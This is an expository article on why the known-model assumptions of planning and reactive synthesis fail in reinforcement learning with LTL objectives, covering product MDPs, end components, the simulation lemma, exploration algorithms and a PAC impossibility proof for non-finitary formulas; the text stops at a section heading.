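# Known-model assumptions of planning and synthesis that fail in reinforcement learning

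## What a planner or synthesis tool is given, and what a learner is given

Automated planning and reactive synthesis compute a policy, which is a rule for choosing an agent's actions. The user supplies a mathematical model of the environment and a specification of what should happen in it over time. For example, a specification might require a robot to always avoid obstacles and eventually reach all of its targets. The algorithm's correctness proof guarantees that no other policy meets the specification with a higher probability than the one it returns. Reinforcement learning looks for the same kind of policy without being given the model. The agent acts, observes the outcome and improves with experience.

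Researchers combined planning and synthesis with reinforcement learning because rewards are hard to write. A reinforcement learner normally pursues a numerical reward that someone has to design. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must carry boxes without collisions. Its designer has to decide when rewards arrive, how a collision weighs against a successful movement, and how finely to reward partial progress, and these decisions shape what the robot learns. A specification such as "eventually at the target, and never at an obstacle" avoids these decisions. But the algorithms that turn specifications into provably optimal policies need information that a learner lacks. Most importantly, they assume that the environment's transition probabilities are known in advance, as *A Framework for Transforming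 Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) points out.

### Environments, propositions and formulas

Both fields commonly model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an MDP as a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π chooses an action, possibly at random, based on the current state or the whole history so far. Together, the MDP and a fixed policy determine the probabilities of runs, which are infinite sequences of states.

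Specifications are written in terms of propositions rather than states. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement such as "at the depot". A labelling function L lists the propositions true in each state, which turns a run of states into a run of labels. The same specification can then apply to two warehouses with different floor plans, provided each has its own labelling function.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators: X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). Yang and colleagues translate three standard control problems into it:

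- Cart-Pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole balanced, becomes G up: the pole always stays up.
- Mountain-Car, where a weak car must climb a hill, becomes F goal: the car eventually reaches the goal.
- Pendulum-Swing-Up becomes F G up: from some moment on, the pendulum stays up for good.

G up, F goal and F G up differ in whether a finite observation can prove or disprove them. One fall disproves G up, but no finite stretch of balancing proves it. Reaching the goal proves F goal, which no finite delay can disprove. F G up allows any finite number of falls, so no finite record decides it either way. A fixed number of steps is always enough to decide a finitary formula such as a ∧ X a ("a now and at the next step").

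The value of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run w under that policy has labels satisfying the formula φ:

V^π = Pr( L(w) ⊨ φ ).

An optimal policy achieves the largest possible value V*, and an ε-optimal policy comes within ε of it. Either may need memory. For example, in a 2026 *Communications of the ACM* overview by Alur and the same co-authors, also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a robot starts in region A and must visit X, return to A and then visit E. The right move in A depends on whether the robot has already visited X, which can't be determined from its position.

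### Synthesis on a known MDP

A reader can follow the algorithm by hand in a four-state environment from Jothimurugan and colleagues. In the initial state s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ or s₃, each with probability one half, and action a₂ leads to s₂. Every action in s₂ leads to s₁ with a small probability ε and otherwise stays in s₂. No action leaves s₁ or s₃. The specification is F s₁, "eventually reach s₁".

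The tool first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads one set of propositions per time step and changes state accordingly. A common choice is the deterministic Rabin automaton. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines its acceptance condition as a list of pairs (B, G) of state sets, where a run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. For F G up, two automaton states are enough, with "not up" in B and "up" in G. The formula F s₁ also needs two, "waiting" and "done". However, the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the model checker PRISM made Rabin its default condition because it was more efficient than the Muller and parity conditions.

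The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the environment state and q is the automaton state. When the environment moves from s to s′, the automaton reads the label L(s′) and moves from q according to its transition rules. The transition probabilities come from the environment. For the robot that must visit X and come back, "in A, X not yet visited" and "in A, X visited" are different states, so a policy on the product can choose actions based on the current state alone. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes the construction as a principled way of augmenting the state space for a temporal objective.

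The tool then uses end components to find where in the product a run can settle and still satisfy the formula. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) define an end component as a non-empty set of state-action pairs that is closed and strongly connected. Closed means that every transition of non-zero probability from a pair in the set leads to a state that also has an action in the set, and strongly connected means that the agent can get from any state in the set to any other without leaving it. A maximal end component (MEC) is one that no larger end component contains. As *Automata with Generalized Rabin Pairs for Probabilistic Model Checking and LTL Synthesis* (2013) notes, overlapping end components merge into a larger one, so no state belongs to two MECs.

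*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives two facts that make end components useful. Inside an end component, there is a strategy that stays forever and visits every state-action pair with probability 1. Under any strategy, the run reaches some end component with probability 1. The long-run outcome therefore depends on where the agent settles. With a Rabin automaton, an end component is winning if, for some pair, it contains a state from G and none from B, a test set out in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014). A maximal end component that fails this test may still contain a smaller one that passes, so the tool has to check the end components inside it.

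In the four-state example, s₁ forms an accepting end component and s₃ a rejecting one. State s₂ forms none, since every action there has some chance of leaving. In general, a program finds the components by splitting the transition graph into strongly connected parts, deleting the actions that can lead out of their part, and repeating until nothing changes. This takes time polynomial in the number of product states. The result depends only on which transition probabilities are zero, not on how large the others are.

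The last step does need the sizes. Writing W for the union of the accepting end components, the tool sets V = 1 on W and solves

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

for the remaining states. The solution at the initial state is the highest probability of reaching W, which equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. In the example the equation for s₂ reads V(s₂) = ε + (1 − ε)·V(s₂), which gives V(s₂) = 1. Action a₂ is thus worth 1 and action a₁ only 0.5. The result is the same for ε = 0.1 and for ε = 10⁻⁹. At ε = 0, however, s₂ becomes a trap, the value of a₂ drops from 1 to 0, and a₁ is the better choice. A planner handles this jump without difficulty because the model states whether ε is zero.

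Tools often solve the equation by repeated substitution, keeping a lower and an upper bound on V and stopping when the two are close, but the bounds may never get close. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has an even chance of landing in a pair of non-target states that lead only to each other. Each state's upper bound is computed from the other's, so both stay at 1, and the bounds at the initial state stay at 0.5 and 1 forever. The remedy is to collapse each maximal end component into a single state and give it the value 0 if it contains no target and has no exit. The bounds at the initial state then meet at 0.5. The problem is worse when the model is unknown, because collapsing a set of states is only valid if it really is an end component, and one overlooked exit makes the collapse wrong.

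### Where the four assumptions enter

The first assumption is that the transitions are known. The algorithm uses the transition graph to find end components and the transition probabilities in the final maximisation. Errors in the graph and errors in the probabilities have different effects. In the four-state example, mistaking ε = 0.1 for ε = 0.2 does no harm, but mistaking a tiny ε for zero reverses the decision.

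The algorithm also requires a finite symbolic state space. It builds the product by listing every pair (s, q), then searches a graph with those pairs as nodes and stores a number for each. If a robot's position is a pair of real numbers, its states can't be listed until someone divides the floor into cells, and the cells only approximate the real environment.

Propositions must be evaluated correctly both when the product is built and when the policy runs, because the product's transitions depend on L(s′) and the policy uses L(s′) to track the automaton's state. If a detector wrongly reports that the robot has visited X, the automaton advances and the policy pursues the next part of the task. In a one-way automaton, such as the one for F s₁, later correct readings cannot reverse the mistake.

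The fourth assumption is that the tool can search the game to the end, and it applies to environments with an opponent. An MDP models chance but no opponent. When another agent chooses some of the moves, the last step has to find a strategy that works against every choice that agent could make. The standard method computes backwards from the winning positions, which requires a list of everything the opponent could do. A sample of past play does not supply that list.

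These assumptions come from several traditions. Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso's textbook *Automated Planning* (2004) lists the restrictive assumptions of classical planning, including a finite set of states, full observability and actions with a single predictable outcome. The game comes from reactive synthesis. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner (1989) asked for a program that satisfies an LTL formula whatever inputs its environment provides, which makes the environment the program's opponent. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis (1995) worked out the case in which the environment is random with known probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues summarise their method in two stages. The first computes the states from which some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, and it depends only on the transition graph. The second maximises the probability of reaching those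 states.

### What a learner has instead

In the standard learning problem, the agent knows the states, actions and initial state, but P is unknown. Alur and colleagues describe the agent's access to the environment as two functions. Calling step(a) performs action a in the current state and returns a next state drawn according to P. Calling reset() puts the environment back in s₀. The functions may belong to a simulation or to a physical robot, where a reset can mean that somebody carries the robot back to the start.

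Some theoretical work gives the learner more access through a generative model, a sampler that returns a next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses, including states the agent has never reached. Yang and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the special case in which the algorithm must either continue from the state it just sampled or reset. A task that is impossible with a generative model is therefore also impossible for an ordinary learner, and any guarantee for an ordinary learner also holds for one with a generative model.

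A rare transition can be much harder to observe in simulated runs than with a generative model. Palasamudram and colleagues show that one simulated run includes the rarest transition with probability at least (μ · p / |A|)^|S|, where μ is the share of actions chosen at random and p is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. For ten states, two actions, p = 0.1 and fully random behaviour, this bound is about 10⁻¹³. The bound is conservative, and the actual probability is higher in most environments. With a generative model, however, the same transition would appear after at most ten samples on average, once the algorithm queried the right state and action.

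A learner can still carry out part of the synthesis algorithm. It can translate the formula into an automaton and simulate the product without any knowledge of the environment. To simulate the product, it calls step(a), reads the label of the new state and advances the automaton itself. Alur and colleagues formalise this construction as a reduction that works without P. The learner cannot search the transition graph or maximise over transition probabilities, because it is given neither. The standard setting withdraws only the first of the four assumptions, so the learner still has a finite list of states and, through the simulator, a correct labelling function.

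Since samples are random, an unlucky sequence can mislead any learner. The usual promise is therefore "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the definition of Yang and colleagues, an algorithm draws a sequence T of N transitions and outputs a policy π_T. It is PAC if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, some finite N ensures

Pr( V^π_T ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A learning algorithm is sample-efficient if N grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, |S| and |A|. Alur and colleagues instead use N to bound the number of mistakes. Their learner outputs a policy at every iteration, and with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these policies are worse than optimal by more than ε. Those mistakes can occur at any iteration. N may be any function, polynomial or not, of the number of states, the number of actions, the size of the specification, 1/δ and 1/ε.

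The transition probabilities appear in neither list. The practical reason, according to Jothimurugan and colleagues, is that a learner must be able to compute N from known quantities to determine when to stop. If the formula for N contained an unknown probability, the theorem could still be true, but the learner could not determine whether it had sampled enough.

### The running example

Yang and colleagues use a pair of three-state environments to show how much this difference matters. The agent starts in state g. One action leads to state h with probability p, the other leads to state q with probability p, and either action leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p. Neither h nor q leads back to g. Action a₁ leads to h in one environment, and a₂ leads to h in the other. The learner does not know which environment it is in. The specification is F h.

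A planner computes the answer from the model. State h forms an accepting end component and q forms a rejecting one. State g forms none, because both actions can leave it. Repeating the action that leads to h satisfies the formula with probability 1 for every p above zero, although the expected wait of 1/p steps may be long. Repeating the other action satisfies it with probability 0.

The learner can identify the environment only by seeing the agent leave g, and one departure under either action is enough. Until then, the agent has stayed in g whichever action it took, so the learner can only guess. After N attempts, the probability of having seen no departure is (1 − p)^N. With N = 1,000, this is about 37 per cent for p = 0.001 and 99.9 per cent for p = 0.000001. A generative model would not help, because the agent is already in the only state where the learner can get this information.

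Removing an assumption can have three kinds of outcome, and small changes to this example produce all three. With F h and no information about p, the guarantee is lost, because for any N fixed in advance there is a p so small that the learner will probably have no useful evidence. Yang and colleagues base their impossibility theorem on this pair.

Suppose instead that a reliable source tells the learner that p is at least 0.01. The learner can then calculate in advance that 299 attempts give it a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing a departure. This guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If p is really 0.0001, there is a chance of about 97 per cent that the learner sees no departure in 299 attempts and has to guess. Seeing none would give it reason to doubt the source, since the probability of that is below 5 per cent when p is at least 0.01, but the learner still would not know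 which action leads to h.

Suppose instead that the learner doesn't have the extra fact and the goal is to reach h within ten steps. The best policy succeeds with probability at most 10p. If p is below ε/10, even the wrong action is within ε of optimal. If p is at least ε/10, (10/ε)·ln(1/δ) attempts, rounded up, show a departure with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 300 attempts. The learner gets its PAC guarantee without knowing anything about p, so the only effect of the missing model is that the learner needs samples.

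## Where unknown probabilities cost samples and nothing more

The ten-step deadline made the running example learnable because a transition too rare to appear in the sample was also too rare to matter. The same reasoning applies in every finite MDP, as long as the objective has a deadline or discounts later events. The simulation lemma generalizes it by bounding how much a policy's value can change when estimates replace the true transition probabilities. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* and used it to give the first learning algorithm with a polynomial sample bound for general MDPs.

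### The simulation lemma

The lemma is about rewards. Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1. A policy's value is then either its expected total reward over H steps or its expected discounted reward, in which a payment t steps ahead counts γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. Let P̂ be the learner's estimate of P. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between P and P̂ over all next states, and suppose this sum never exceeds ε_T. If the learner knows the rewards exactly, then for every policy π

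|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ γ·ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²) with discounting, and

|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ ε_T·H(H − 1)/4 over H steps.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both forms. The horizon appears twice because the model can be wrong at each of the H steps, and each error can affect all the remaining rewards.

The total reward for satisfying a formula with a deadline is at most 1, so the error bound grows at most linearly with the horizon H. In the product MDP, the state after H steps records whether the run has satisfied the formula. At each step, the true and estimated transition distributions share at least 1 − ε_T/2 of their probability mass. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting state distributions after H steps share at least (1 − ε_T/2)^H. The two satisfaction probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H, which is no more than H·ε_T/2.

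A learner has to choose a policy as well as evaluate one. If it runs the estimated model's best policy in the real environment, it loses at most twice the lemma's bound compared with the truly best policy. The model may undervalue the truly best policy by up to the bound and overvalue the chosen policy by up to the same amount.

Kearns and Singh's original proof shows why the learner doesn't need to know how small the transition probabilities are. The proof sets aside every transition with probability at most β. In an environment with N states, a walk of T steps crosses one of these with probability at most βNT, so they contribute little to the value. For the other transitions, an error of α in the probability is a relative error of at most α/β, and over T steps these relative errors compound to a factor between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T. Setting β = √α keeps both effects small. An accuracy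 α of order (ε/(N·T·G))², where G is the largest possible return in T steps, keeps the total error below ε. The argument works for any transition probabilities, but it needs a finite T.

The bounds get worse quickly as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. An error of ε_T = 0.001 gives a bound of 4.95, which is still informative. An error of 0.05 gives 247.5, which is useless. Lobel and Parr replace the discounted bound with

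1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which gives 4.72 and 71.2 for the same two errors. They also construct a pair of environments that differ by exactly this amount, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. In one environment, a state pays 1 forever. In the other, the agent slips from that state into a worthless one with probability ε_T/2 per step. As γ approaches 1, even a tiny chance of slipping eventually costs almost everything.

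*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the policy visits the state and action where it occurs, so errors at states and actions the policy never visits do not count. The paper treats the dependence on the horizon as unavoidable and tries to improve how the learner fits its model.

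### The running example with a deadline

Let p = 0.000001 and let the objective be "reach h within 10 steps". A learner that has seen no departure from g estimates that the agent stays there with probability 1. The true probability is 1 − p, so ε_T is 2p. The bound for formulas is then 1 − (1 − p)^10, or about 0.00001. This matches the actual gap between the best policy, which succeeds with probability about 0.00001, and the worst, which never succeeds, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.00001.

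With a longer deadline, the learner can lose more from a wrong guess, and it needs more attempts before it can safely guess. By the same argument as for ten steps, (H/ε)·ln(1/δ) attempts are enough for a deadline of H steps.

| Deadline (steps) | Cost of a wrong guess when p = 0.000001 | Attempts needed for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | about 30 million |

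The learner can calculate the last column in advance for any deadline, without knowing p. The number becomes infinite only when there is no deadline.

Discounting has a similar effect, because multiplying future rewards by γ is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average. If reaching h gives a reward of 1, the best policy in the example has a value of about 0.0001 and the worst has a value of 0.

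### Every finitary formula is learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that every finitary formula has a PAC algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples. (The other half of their theorem rules this out for every other LTL formula.) The proof turns the formula into a reward problem:

1. Translate the formula into a finite automaton with an accepting state. Since a fixed number of steps decides the formula, the automaton has no loops except at its terminal states.
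2. Let H be the length of the longest path from the automaton's start to a terminal state.
3. Simulate the product MDP, paying 1 when the automaton first enters the accepting state and 0 at every other step. A run earns 1 in total if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so the expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability.
4. Run a PAC algorithm for H-step rewards on the product.

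For the last step they use ORLC, an algorithm that Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, it needs

( |S|·|A|·H³/ε² + |S|²·|A|·H⁴/ε ) · log(1/δ)

transitions, where S is now the set of product states. The learner knows every quantity in this expression before it starts.

The guarantee is general, but it requires many samples. For "reach h within 10 steps", an automaton with 12 states is enough, with ten to count the steps, one for success and one for failure. Combined with the three environment states, that makes 36 product states. At ε = 0.1, the expression in brackets comes to about 266 million, although 300 attempts are enough in this environment. The bound is so much larger because it has to cover every MDP of that size and treats the whole product as unknown, even though the learner built the automaton itself.

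Long formulas require even more samples because their automata can be very large, and plain LTL makes formulas long. For example, "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, so some researchers use specification languages with explicit time limits.

### Objectives whose later steps matter less and less

Many objectives have no fixed deadline but still depend mostly on the early part of a run. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the positive result to these, treating an objective as a function that gives each infinite run a score. The objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other, so the first H steps of any run are enough to predict its score to within ε.

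A finitary formula meets this condition exactly, because the score is final after H steps. Discounted reward also meets it. Kearns and Singh calculate that the rewards after the first (1/(1 − γ))·ln(R/(ε(1 − γ))) steps add at most ε, where R is the largest reward per step. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 922 steps. The formula F h fails the condition, because a run that has stayed in g for H steps may still score 1 or 0, however large H is.

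A random time limit gives an intermediate case. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) considers a robot on a slippery grid that must reach a goal without stepping on water. With a fixed limit of 15 steps, this is a finitary formula. The paper then draws the limit from a geometric distribution with a mean of 15 steps. No finite number of steps is then certain to determine the score, since the limit could be arbitrarily long. But if two runs agree for T steps, their scores can differ only when the limit is longer than T, which has probability (14/15)^T. This probability is below 0.01 after 67 steps, so a learner can ignore everything later and lose very little.

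The general proof also cuts the objective off after H steps, fills in an arbitrary continuation to compute the score, and treats that score as a reward given at step H. ORLC then learns a policy for the shortened problem. The truncation and learning errors add up, and the algorithm makes both small enough to keep their total below ε.

This proof shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be large. An arbitrary objective may depend on every detail of the history, so the algorithm treats each history of states and actions as a separate state. With three states, two actions and ten steps, there are 6^10 full-length histories, or about 60 million, compared with 36 product states for the deadline formula. Yang and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the number of samples be polynomial.

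Continuity guarantees that a suitable H exists, but a learner also has to find it, so the 2023 paper adds a second condition, computability. An objective is computable if a program can read a run step by step and output its score to any requested accuracy after finitely many steps. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and a program can calculate H from ε. The learner then needs only finitely many samples and finite computation. Both conditions depend only on the objective, so a designer can check them without knowing anything about the environment.

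Yang and colleagues use computability to settle three open cases: discounted reward machines, a discounted reward scheme that approximates LTL, and geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a random time limit. They also construct an objective that is learnable but not continuous, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the scheme that approximates LTL, the guarantee covers only the discounted score at fixed discount factors. Depending on the unknown transition probabilities, the policy with the best score may not be the one most likely to satisfy the original formula.

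### Reaching the states worth sampling

The simulation lemma assumes that the learner already has good estimates, and getting them can take many samples. Unlike a planner, which can start at the goal and work backward, a learner has to find the goal first.

In a chain of 20 states with a goal at the end, one action in each state advances the agent and the other returns it to state 1. Advancing from state 20 reaches the goal. A planner with the model can work backward from the goal, one state at a time, and find the optimal policy in 20 steps. A learner that chooses actions uniformly at random reaches the goal only when it advances 20 times in a row, which takes 2^21 − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million. For a chain of 40 states, the average is about 2.2 trillion.

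In the running example, h was rare under every policy, so a learner that missed it lost little value. In the chain, the goal is rare only because the learner acts at random. The right policy always reaches it in 20 steps, so a learner that never finds it may lose the full value of 1. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical overview, uses a similar chain to prove that greedy exploration, which mostly repeats whatever has worked so far, cannot quickly discover a good policy in some environments.

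A learner can do much better by seeking out what it has not tried. Kearns and Singh call a state known once the learner has tried every action there often enough for accurate estimates. They prove that, at any time, either some policy that uses only the known states comes within α of the best T-step return, or some policy reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability above α/G. Their algorithm, E³, computes the best policy of each kind from its partial model and uses this result to choose which to run. In the running example with a ten-step deadline, this rule lets the learner stop without ever seeing h, because no policy is likely enough to get there. In the chain, the rule keeps sending the agent further along.

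R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) reaches the same result with a single calculation. It starts from an optimistic model in which every untried action gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives it forever. The learner computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps. When it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry with the observed frequencies and recomputes the policy. If the learner mostly stays among the known entries, the simulation lemma applies and the policy is close to optimal; otherwise, it collects data that it lacked. Each entry can become known only once, so the learner explores for a limited number of steps.

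Suppose the learner on the chain knows that each action always has the same result in a given state, so one trial is enough. In the worst case, it tries the returning action first in every state. For state k, this takes one step to return, k − 1 steps to walk back and one step to advance. The total is 230 steps for 20 states, compared with 2.1 million for random actions. For 40 states, it is 860.

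When outcomes are random, the learner has to repeat each trial, and the proven bounds become very large. Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees near-optimal average reward after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. But their proof requires roughly (4·N·T·R/ε)³ trials of each action in each state. With 21 states including the goal, T = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 4.7 trillion, far more than random behaviour needs to find the end of this chain. Only on much longer chains is the polynomial bound smaller than the number of trials random behaviour needs. The guarantee is most useful where the agent can get from any state to any other, since an agent that falls into a trap while exploring cannot use what it learns.

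A learner can be optimistic without building a model. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied tasks in which an agent must reach a goal it knows nothing about. Earlier work had concluded that simple reinforcement learning needs exponential time for such tasks, even when actions have predictable results. They proved that either a small penalty for every action or different initial values can make the problem tractable. With a penalty, an action looks slightly worse each time it fails to reach the goal, so the learner turns to actions it has tried less often.

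### Reusing each transition for every automaton state

A temporal specification increases the exploration needed, because the learner has to know what to do in every combination of environment state and automaton state. Reward machines make it possible to avoid most of the extra sampling. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a machine with states u₁, u₂ and u₃ specifies the rewards in a small grid with two fire squares and a goal. The machine starts in u₁. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to u₂. Stepping into fire moves it to u₃, where there is no further reward.

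Suppose an agent walks through the fire and then steps onto the goal. The machine is in u₃, so the step gives no reward, and an ordinary learner finds out only that this step is worthless after a fire. But the agent would have moved the same way if the machine had been in u₁. The learner can also look up and learn from the reward of 1 that the machine would have given in that case.

Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced this kind of reuse in 2018 and later called the extra data counterfactual experiences. After observing a move from s to s′ under action a, the learner uses the label L(s′) to compute the next machine state u′ and the reward for every machine state u. It then updates its estimates as if the agent had moved from each (s, u) to the corresponding (s′, u′). With three machine states, every real step produces three updates. These updates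 introduce no bias, because the machine's state doesn't affect P(s′ | s, a) and the learner knows the machine's rules exactly.

The saving grows with the size of the automaton. A learner that treats the product as unknown has to estimate a separate distribution for every action in every product state, whereas with reuse it needs only one for every action in every environment state. An error of ε_T in the environment model is also still an error of ε_T in the product, because the automaton's next state is certain once s′ is known. Computing a policy can still take a long time when the automaton is huge, but the extra computation needs no more samples.

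In the 20-state chain, suppose the task is to reach the goal ten times, with one step back to state 1 after each of the first nine visits. The automaton counts the visits. An optimistic learner without reuse explores the chain again for each count, taking up to 230 steps each time, and may need 2,309 steps in total. With reuse, it needs to explore the chain only once. The ten visits then take at most 419 steps: 230 for the first, 20 for each of the other nine, and nine steps back. Reuse does not shorten the first search. A learner that acts at random still needs about 2.1 million steps to reach the goal for the first time, because until then it has no transitions from the far end of the chain to reuse.

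## Why no finite sample settles an objective without a deadline

In the running example, the number of attempts the learner needs grows in proportion to the deadline, so without a deadline no number is large enough. The other half of Yang and colleagues' theorem generalizes this: for every non-finitary LTL formula, no algorithm has a PAC guarantee that covers all environments, even with a generative model.

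In the running example, the theorem rules out only a single N, fixed in advance, that works for every p. For any given p above zero, enough samples will reveal the right action. The theorem therefore does not make any single environment unlearnable, and good benchmark results are compatible with it. Yang notes that many algorithms learn to balance the pole in Cart-Pole, but none could guarantee a near-optimal policy if the cart were on a planet with unknown laws of physics.

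### The proof on the running example

The two environments of the running example are world 1, where a₁ leads to h, and world 2, where a₂ leads to h. The proof for F h has three steps.

1. No policy is good in both worlds. The agent leaves g with probability p at every step, whatever it does, so it leaves eventually with probability 1. If it leaves by a₁, it reaches h in world 1 and q in world 2, and if it leaves by a₂, the reverse happens. Every departure is a success in exactly one world, so a policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1. Memory and randomness do not change this. For example, choosing the action by a coin flip gives 0.5 in each world. Since the best policy for each world succeeds there with probability 1, no policy is ε-optimal in both when ε is below 0.5.
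2. Samples without a departure are useless for telling the worlds apart, because any such sequence is equally likely in both. The learner therefore chooses its policy in the same way in both worlds, and the result is ε-optimal in at most one of them. In at least one world, it fails at least half the time.
3. The probability that N samples contain no departure is at least (1 − p)^N. In the worse world, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N, and a PAC guarantee needs this to be no more than δ.

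Solving for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound gives these numbers:

| p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |
| 0.000000001 | about 1.6 billion |

For small p, the bound is close to ln(1/(2δ))/p, so it grows without limit as p approaches 0. No algorithm can get by with fewer samples on this pair, and a simple one matches the bound by trying N times to leave g and guessing if the agent never leaves.

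The tolerance ε does not appear in the bound, so without a deadline, a learner that must get within 0.49 of optimal needs as many samples as one that must get within 0.01. With a ten-step deadline, doubling the allowed error halves the number of attempts needed.

The definition of sample efficiency requires N to be polynomial, but no formula for N in terms of ε, δ, |S| and |A| would work, even a non-polynomial one. There are three states and two actions here, so for ε = δ = 0.1 any such formula gives a single number, say one million. If p is 0.0000001, the learner sees no departure in one million samples with probability of about 90 per cent. In one of the worlds it therefore fails with probability of at least 45 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent that δ allows.

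A learner could also decide when to stop while sampling, for example by continuing until the agent leaves g. In the two worlds above, this takes 1/p attempts on average. But if p can also be zero, the learner may never stop, because the agent never leaves g when p is zero. A rule that does stop when p is zero must give up after some finite run of failed attempts. The same run is almost as likely when p is tiny but positive, and then the learner gives up too early and has to guess.

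### Carrying the proof to every other formula

So far the proof covers only F h. To extend it to other formulas, Yang and colleagues use infinite sequences of labels that they call uncommittable. A sequence is uncommittable if it ends in an endless loop and, after any number of passes through that loop, switching to a different continuation can still change whether the formula is satisfied.

Written out, the sequence consists of a finite opening w_a followed by a finite block w_b repeated forever. It is an uncommittable accepting word if the formula accepts it, but there are finite blocks w_c and w_d such that the formula rejects

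w_a, then w_b repeated i times, then w_c, then w_d forever

for every i. For an uncommittable rejecting word, "accepts" and "rejects" change places. Each formula below has at least one such word.

| Formula | Endless loop | Verdict on the loop | Change that reverses it at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F h | never h | violated | h occurs once |
| G up | always up | satisfied | one fall |
| F G up | always down | violated | up from now on |
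| G F check ("check again and again, forever") | check at every step | satisfied | no more checks |

The finitary formula a ∧ X a has none, because nothing that happens after the second step can change the verdict.

Any uncommittable word yields a pair of environments like the running example. A chain of states with the labels of w_a and then w_b replaces the single state g. Moves along the chain are deterministic until the final state. From there, the agent returns to the start of the w_b part with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it leaves through exit h or exit q, depending on its action and on which of the two environments it is in.

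If the word is accepting, the labels beyond h repeat w_b forever, and those beyond q carry w_c and then repeat w_d. If the word is rejecting, the two sets of labels swap places. In both cases, a run that leaves through h satisfies the formula and a run that leaves through q violates it, so a policy satisfies the formula with exactly the probability that it reaches h. The lower bound for F h therefore applies unchanged. The length of the chains depends on the formula but not on p, so the number of states stays fixed as p shrinks.

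Three states are enough for G F check. States g and h have the label "check", and q does not. An agent in g performs a check at every step, so its record looks perfect, but it eventually moves to either h, where the checks continue, or q, where they stop permanently. A learner that has only seen the agent in g cannot tell which action leads to h and which leads to q.

We still need to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. The proof uses two classes from Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's 1987 classification of temporal properties. A guarantee formula, such as F h, is one that some finite record proves whenever it is true. A safety formula, such as G up, is one that some finite record disproves whenever it is false. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both classes, so a non-finitary formula lies outside at least one.

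If a formula is not a guarantee formula, its deterministic Rabin automaton has a reachable accepting cycle from which a path leads to a rejecting cycle. Without such a path, any run that entered an accepting cycle would satisfy the formula, whatever happened next. The finite record up to that point would then prove the formula, making it a guarantee formula. The labels along this route give the four blocks: w_a on the way to the accepting cycle, w_b around it, w_c on the way from it to the rejecting cycle, and w_d around the rejecting cycle. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the automaton of a formula that is not a safety formula has a rejecting cycle with a path to an accepting one.

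### An independent proof for safety

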